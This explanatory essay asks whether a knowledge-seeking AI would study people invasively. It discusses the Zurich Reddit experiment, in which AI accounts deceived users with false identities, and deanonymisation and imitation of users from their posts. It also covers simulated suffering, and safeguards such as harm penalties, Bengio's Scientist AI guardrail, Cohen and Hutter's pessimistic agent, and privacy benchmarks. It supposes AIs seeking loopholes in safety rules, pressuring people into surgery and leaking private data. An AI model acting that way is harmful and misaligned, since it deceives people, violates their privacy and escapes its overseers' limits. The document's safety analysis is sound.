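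The Zurich team had years of the forum's arguments, including which ones had won deltas. But those records couldn't show how people would respond to new arguments from an AI, so the researchers tested AI arguments on the forum's users. OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of the forum to test its models' persuasiveness. The forum's moderators cited this as research that had not experimented on anyone without consent, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). In the Zurich case, people chose to experiment on the users, but an AI trying to learn how real people would respond to new arguments would face the same gap in the records.

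Some of the AI accounts claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent. They argued that revealing the AI would have made the study impossible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The university at first called the risks minimal. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst countered that researchers have to tell participants about even low risks. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned that the profiling might have broken the law, according to Swissinfo. The university later told 404 Media that the results would not be published.

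It is hard to say how much the experiment hurt anyone. In Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, a chatbot covertly argued against people's opinions on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. The Zurich users had asked for counterarguments, so the effect on them may have been closer to the larger figure. But changing the minds of people who asked for arguments does not obviously harm them. The deception is easier to object to. It may also have hurt people who never read the AI's comments, if they stopped trusting that people on the forum were real.

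### Did the authors agree to this?

Few of the people whose writing trained today's models were asked for permission. OpenAI has an agreement to train on Reddit's content, but it made that agreement with the company rather than with its users, many of whom wrote their comments long before ChatGPT existed.

One defence is that learning from public text is like reading. Anyone may read a public post, remember it and draw conclusions about its author. A novelist who spends years on internet forums learning how people quarrel doesn't need anyone's consent to write convincing quarrels. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents relied on clues a skilled investigator would recognize. If learning required consent, authors could forbid others to learn from what they had chosen to publish.

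Lermen and colleagues reply that piecing together a person's comments now takes less effort. People posted on the reasonable assumption that no one would spend hours piecing together ten years of their comments, and for most of them this was enough protection. A company can also copy a model as often as it likes, whereas a human reader can't pass on everything they have learned about an author to millions of people. And authors who change their minds can't undo this, because deleting their posts doesn't remove what existing models have learned from them.

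A model can also imitate a real person. Desai and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 imitate Reddit users, given only a username and the name of a forum. They showed the imitations to the same model and asked who had written them. For 74 of 166 accounts that were familiar to the model and that it had recognized from real comments, it attributed at least one of two imitations to the real user. The test doesn't show that the imitations would fool human readers.

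Suppose Ana's manager asks whether she is thinking of leaving, and she declines to answer. The manager could then ask a digital twin built from her posts. If the twin is right, the manager learns what Ana chose not to share. If it is wrong, Ana may lose a promotion because of a plan she never had. The twins in earlier studies captured so little about individuals that a wrong answer seems the greater danger at present.

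The comparison with reading is most convincing when a model learns how people in general argue or grieve, since any one author contributes almost nothing to the result. It is much less convincing when someone uses one person's posts to build a model of that person. An AI seeking complete knowledge of people would learn both about people in general and about particular individuals.

### Could the model itself suffer?

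The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for the mistreatment of minds inside a computer. An AI could commit it just by trying to predict people. To predict how a crowd would behave in a fire, it might simulate the people in such detail that the simulated people were conscious and felt terror, then delete them and try a different fire. Nobody else might ever know, because nothing outside the computer would change.

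The worry depends on how the prediction works. A regression that adds up weighted facts about Ana might correctly predict that she would panic in a fire, but nothing in it resembles panic. A faithful emulation would reproduce the processes in her brain that make her panic. If those processes make panic feel like something, the emulation would presumably feel panic too. Chalmers has argued that a system whose parts did the same jobs as the parts of a conscious brain would also be conscious.

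It is harder to tell whether a language model could suffer. Language models are far more complicated than a regression, and they may need to represent a frightened woman's fear to continue a story about her. But like the model of planetary orbits, they may predict well without reproducing the mechanism. Nobody knows how closely a model would have to copy a person's inner workings to predict what that person would do in every situation, or how close a copy would have to be before it could suffer.

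Sceptics reply that simulated pain may hurt nobody, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet. They think consciousness depends on something physical about living brains that a computer lacks, however exact its calculations. Those who worry about simulated pain answer that simulating some processes reproduces them, as when a simulated calculator really adds numbers. The two sides disagree about whether pain is one of these processes, and there is no agreed test to settle it.

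A sceptic can also point out that an AI would rarely need to simulate people in so much detail. Even the AI in Alexander's scenario on Astral Codex Ten runs mostly crude simulations. But an AI that seeks complete knowledge might still build faithful emulations to find out how people work inside.

Such an AI couldn't build an exact emulation of Ana from her records alone, but it could fill the gaps with guesses that produced a working human brain. The result might be quite unlike Ana, but if emulations can suffer, it could still suffer.

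### How these harms compare with invasive study

An AI that dissects a living person to learn about them harms them in the process. Inferring someone's income from their posts doesn't change their body or daily life, and any other harm depends on what someone does with the answer. The person may never find out, which spares them distress but also means they can't object.

For almost everyone, dissection would be far worse than having a model guess their age or recognize their writing. But someone hiding from a violent former partner, or criticizing a dictatorship under a false name, could die because an AI identified them.

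Learning from records can also affect far more people. At $1 to $4 per profile, an AI could try to identify a million people for a few million dollars, without capturing any of them. If one identification in 100,000 led to a killing, a rate chosen purely for illustration, identifying all 8 billion people would get about 80,000 people killed, many more than the few thousand whom Alexander imagined an AI dissecting.

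Simulation could involve even larger numbers, and suffering as severe as any in a laboratory. If there were a 1% chance that faithful emulations can suffer, and an AI put a million of them through a simulated fire, the expected number of victims would be 10,000, with a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of a million. An AI that ran such emulations to avoid experimenting on living people might therefore do more harm than one that experimented on a few people.

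## What could keep a learning system from invasive study?

An AI has reason to study people invasively only if it wants knowledge about them, human records leave gaps in that knowledge, invasive study would fill those gaps, and no other goal, such as avoiding harm to people, outweighs what it would learn. A safeguard has to make at least one of these conditions false and keep it false as the AI becomes more capable.

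### Asking for less

The city could tell an AI to predict Ana's commute with 80% accuracy and then stop, rather than to learn everything about her. If the ticket log was enough for that, the AI would have no reason to investigate anything else about her.

But the AI also has to establish that it has reached the target. Suppose its true accuracy is 85%, and it checks its predictions against the log. After 100 trips, the typical error in its estimate is

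√(0.85 × 0.15/100) ≈ 3.6 percentage points

so it can be only about 92% sure that its accuracy is above 80%. After 400 trips it can be about 99.7% sure. After 1,600 the remaining doubt is around one in 100 million, but it never reaches zero. An AI rewarded for being certain would always gain something from another check. Bostrom made a similar point in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* about an AI told to make a fixed number of paperclips, which could never be completely sure that it had succeeded.

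Rereading a ticket log harms nobody, but an AI that had finished with the log might look for other ways to be sure. The city could prevent this by telling it to stop once it was 95% confident or had checked 500 trips.

An accuracy target that records can't meet could lead the AI to study people invasively. If Ana decides partly on a whim and no one could predict her choices from records with more than 85% accuracy, demanding 95% would give the AI a reason to try a brain scan. If that failed, it might try to make her more predictable. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) raises this concern about any AI that maximizes the long-term accuracy of its predictions. The city should therefore choose a target that gentle methods can reach, and let the AI report failure without penalty.

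### Putting a price on harm

A designer could instead leave the AI's reward for knowledge unlimited but subtract points for the harm it does. In the earlier example, a direct measurement of Ana's brain would have provided 2.20 bits, worth 220 points at 100 points per bit, so a penalty of 1,000 points was enough to protect her.

A 1,000-point penalty no longer prevents the measurement when each bit is worth more than 1,000/2.20, or about 455 points, as it might be if a medical treatment depended on the answer. The measurement could also teach the AI about other people. If it yielded another 0.4 bits about each of 20 people who resemble Ana, the total would be 10.2 bits. At 100 points per bit, that would be worth 1,020 points, and the AI would go ahead.

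How the designer applies the penalty also matters. If the AI loses 1,000 points for every person it measures, measuring a million people is no more attractive than measuring one. But if it loses a million points once for the whole programme, the programme becomes worthwhile at about 4,500 people, and measuring more people adds no further penalty.

A designer could prohibit an AI from measuring anyone without consent. The AI would then have to choose the most informative of the remaining options, even if a forbidden one would teach it a thousand times as much. However, its learning goal would still favor the forbidden option, and Bengio and colleagues expect an AI whose safety goal conflicts with its main goal to look for loopholes in the safety goal. It might pressure someone until they agreed to surgery, or pay a clinic to operate on them if the rule covered only its own actions. A prohibition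 can also be too strict, for instance if it stopped a medical AI from testing an unconscious patient's blood. A designer might therefore forbid the worst methods outright and penalize the AI for using the others.

### Limiting what it can measure or imagine

Another approach is to limit the AI's sources of data. Its designer might give it public text and questionnaires answered by volunteers, but no access to cameras, scanners or people's phones. Then invasive study can't reduce its uncertainty, because the results never reach it.

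Keeping a learning system from invasive study would be hard. Published brain scans are records too, so an AI that bought every new dataset about people would be paying others to do the measuring. Approved ways of learning about people can also be invasive. A chatbot limited to conversation could still tell a user that her sister had been in an accident, to see how she reacted.

*Behaviorist genie*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, defines Yudkowsky's "behaviorist genie" as an AI that its designers have kept from modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. A genie here is an AI that carries out limited tasks on command. A summary of the idea on Arbital compares it to the followers of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, in whose day it was unprestigious for scientists to discuss what went on inside people's minds.

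Such an AI would have no hypotheses about the sizes of Ana's synapses, so it would expect to learn nothing from measuring them, like the agent in Aslanides's maze that had found the only dispenser it believed existed. The AI would also be less able to manipulate its programmers and less likely to create a simulated person who could suffer.

Building one would require a reliable way to tell when the AI was modelling a human, including when it modelled something that people partly affect. That covers traffic, prices and nearly everything else a bus company cares about. To rule out simulated people, the designers would also need a test that identified computations that were definitely not persons. The test would have to resist loopholes and still let through enough computations for the AI to be useful. People could approve each new subject by hand, but Arbital points out that this would take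 great vigilance if the AI proposed a new one every second.

Even if the restriction worked, the AI would be badly placed to work out what people want, though it could still be very good at physics and engineering. A commenter on the entry doubts that anyone would accept such a large loss of usefulness for safety. The commenter also thinks that if an AI becomes dangerous only when it starts thinking about people, it must have a deep flaw that would probably cause trouble some other way.

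A simple model of people doesn't rule out cruel experiments either. Skinner learned a great deal about pigeons by keeping them hungry in boxes, without any theory of what a pigeon thinks. An AI that modelled Ana as a list of stimuli and responses might still frighten her to find out how she responds.

### A predictor that wants nothing

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is trying to remove a learning system's desire for knowledge. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit with $40 million from philanthropic backers, to build what he calls Scientist AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, published in November 2026, describes Scientist AI as still being built.

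*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how the system's central part, the Predictor, would work. Before training, software labels each statement in the data with its source. If Ana writes that she rides the bus to help the environment, the software records that she wrote this but leaves open whether it is true. The Predictor then has to estimate the probability of each possible reason, including a fear of driving that she never mentions.

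Training adjusts the Predictor only to explain a fixed set of data, and never rewards it for what happens after someone acts on its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance. Suppose one of its answers led a hospital to scan Ana's brain. The scan might enter the data for a later version, but it couldn't improve the score of the version that gave the answer, so training would give the Predictor no incentive to cause scans.

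*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson et al., 2026) describes how the Scientist AI would respond when two theories fit all past observations equally well. Suppose Ana's records are equally consistent with a fear of driving, which would keep her on the bus 90% of the time if the fare doubled, and with thrift, which would keep her on it 30% of the time. A completeness-seeking AI would want to double the fare to find out which theory is right. The Scientist AI would answer 60%, the average of the two, without seeking to run the test, because it has "no drive to resolve uncertainty through intervention in the world".

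Science needs experiments, though, and the 2025 paper proposes that a Scientist AI help choose them. It would generate a candidate experiment, pick a theory at random with more probable theories picked proportionally more often, and simulate the result that theory predicts. From many such simulations, a neural network would learn to estimate how much information each experiment would provide. Another network would then propose the more informative experiments more often. People would carry out the proposed experiments and add the results to the data.

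The information score does not account for harm. If the network proposed experiments in proportion to their information gain, it would propose the 2.20-bit measurement of Ana's brain 110 times as often as a 0.02-bit study of her remaining messages. Preventing harm would therefore depend entirely on the people in the laboratory and on a guardrail, a check that blocks dangerous or unethical proposals before they reach anyone.

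In the 2025 design, the Scientist AI itself is the guardrail. It estimates the probability that a proposal would violate at least one plausible reading of a safety rule, and blocks the proposal if that probability exceeds a threshold. For example, if a rule forbids harming participants and it is unclear whether secretly recording someone counts as harm, the estimate must account for the reading on which it does.

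The 2026 paper gives a more exact rule for releasing answers. The guardrail compares the probability of a specified harm if the system releases an answer, p₁, with the probability if it withholds the answer, p₀. It withholds the answer if

ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) ≥ α

where the designers choose α. Suppose α is 0.5, and an answer would raise the risk from 1% to 1.5%. The left side is about 0.41, so the guardrail releases the answer. But if ten answers in a row each added that much, the risk would reach about 38%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many acceptable answers can add up to a larger harm, and suggest giving the system a total risk budget to spread over its answers. An AI that proposed a thousand mildly intrusive studies of Ana would need such a budget even if the guardrail judged each study correctly.

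They also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, among those with a similar training error. C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most their product, one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, and that C is small because training never rewards the consequences of an answer. But nobody can calculate either number in practice, so for now the bound mainly shows what researchers would need to establish.

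The argument also covers only dangers that arise within the Predictor. Among the dangers it leaves out, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists deliberate misuse and larger agents built on top of the Predictor. These may be the main dangers for invasive study. A program that ranks experiments does nothing to anyone, but if a laboratory's robots automatically carried out its top-ranked experiment, the combined system would seek information as persistently as any curious AI. LawZero would put searching and tool use in separate code that people can audit. *AI Safety* (2026) similarly treats Scientist AI as one layer of protection, to be combined with independent verification and operational controls. For experiments on people, that could mean requiring an ethics committee's approval before the robots start.

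### A pessimist with a mentor

An AI that acts in the world could still leave risky new actions to someone else. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a theoretical agent that does this. The agent assigns probabilities to many models of how the world might work, then selects the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a threshold β. It picks the plan with the best worst-case outcome across those models. If a human mentor seems likely to do much better, or if every plan could end in zero reward, it asks the mentor to choose the next action.

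Suppose the agent has never dissected anyone. One of its models agrees with everything it has seen so far, but predicts that its reward will drop to zero forever if it dissects someone. No past observation can count against this model more than against the true one. So if β is high enough to include the model, the worst-case reward for dissection is zero, and the agent will do something else or ask the mentor. It doesn't have to care about the person it would dissect, because it avoids dissection to protect its own reward. This is nearly the reverse of the exploration theorem, under which an agent had to keep trying everything.

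Its designers wouldn't have to mention dissection, or even think of it. The same reasoning protects against any event that has never happened in the agent's history, provided the agent's models are rich enough to describe it. The probability that the agent never causes such an event for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w)

Here w is the probability the agent initially gives to the true model of the world, and c is the probability of the model with the catastrophe relative to that of the true model. If w is 1% and c is one in a thousand, β has to be 99.99999% to guarantee 99% safety, and the formula gives no guarantee if β is 95%.

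Cohen and Hutter also proved that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, while the probability that it asks for help falls towards zero. Cohen and colleagues designed a related agent, Mentee, which relies on its mentor to explore and hands over control more often when it expects to learn more by doing so.

No real computer could do the pessimistic agent's calculations except with very simple models of the world, so engineers would have to approximate them and might lose the guarantee. The mentor also has to be trustworthy. If the mentor once hid a camera in someone's home, the agent would have a precedent, and the theorem would no longer rule out hiding one in Ana's. The theorem might still rule out something new in scale, such as filming a whole city. Pessimism also makes the agent avoid good novelties as well as bad ones, so it would leave the first use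 of a new cure to its mentor.

### Rules for human curiosity

People have needed protection from human researchers too. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed untreated syphilis in about 400 Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama. The researchers misled the men about their treatment and withheld penicillin after it had become the standard cure. In 1947, judges at Nuremberg who had tried Nazi doctors declared that a research subject's voluntary consent was essential. The Tuskegee study went on for another 25 years and ended only after a newspaper exposed it.

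Consent rules now have the force of law in many countries, and a researcher can't override a refusal by showing that the results would be valuable. The exceptions are narrow. American rules let researchers enrol some unconscious patients in emergency studies without consent, but only under strict conditions, including a prospect of direct benefit to the patient. An AI could follow the same rules, but the Tuskegee study suggests that someone outside the project would have to be able to see what it was doing.

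Animals can't consent, so other rules protect them. In 1959 the British scientists William Russell and Rex Burch urged researchers to replace animal experiments wherever they could, and otherwise to use fewer animals and cause them less suffering. A 2010 EU directive requires researchers to replace animal experiments wherever a scientifically satisfactory method without live animals is possible. The same requirement would forbid an AI from doing invasive study whenever records or volunteers could answer the question well enough.

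In toxicology, records can sometimes meet this standard. In 2018 Thomas Luechtefeld and colleagues described models that predict whether a chemical is dangerous from the known properties of similar chemicals, including the results of past animal tests. Across nine kinds of hazard, the models' accuracy was between 80% and 95%, averaged over dangerous and harmless chemicals. When laboratories repeated an animal test, they got the same result between 78% and 96% of the time. The two measures differ slightly, but they suggest that for many chemicals another animal test would add little to the existing records.

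The models learned from records of animals that laboratories had poisoned. They may be wrong about a chemical unlike any in the records, or one that affects people differently from rats. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration announced a plan to phase out animal testing requirements for monoclonal antibodies, a class of protein drugs, and then for other drugs. It wants companies to use computer models and tests on human cells instead, and to draw on safety data from countries where people have already taken the drug. The agency aimed to make animal studies the exception within three to five years.

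A duty to replace invasive study with gentler methods only works if the study has a definite question. A regulator can decide whether a model is good enough to show that a shampoo irritates the eyes. But if an AI is trying to learn everything about Ana, no gentler method would be enough, so the duty would never apply. People would have to approve a specific question before anyone could judge the alternatives.

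### Do current agents take more than they need?

Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents handle personal data with restraint. Arman Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) built AgentDAM, a set of simulated web tasks that give an agent access to more private details than it needs. Agents based on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude models sometimes used sensitive details they didn't need, though less often when given instructions about privacy. In a similar test called PrivacyLens, Yijia Shao and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 revealed sensitive information in about 26% of cases and Llama 3 in about 39%, even when the prompt asked them to protect privacy.

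These tests used older models and measured what agents did with data they had already received. An agent booking Ana's bus ticket might carelessly tell the ticket office that she is afraid of driving, but it would not have gone looking for that information. Neither study shows a drive to acquire knowledge for its own sake. To test for one, researchers could leave private files where an agent could open them with a little extra effort, and make clear that nothing in them would help with the task. If the agent kept making that effort, carelessness would be a poor explanation.
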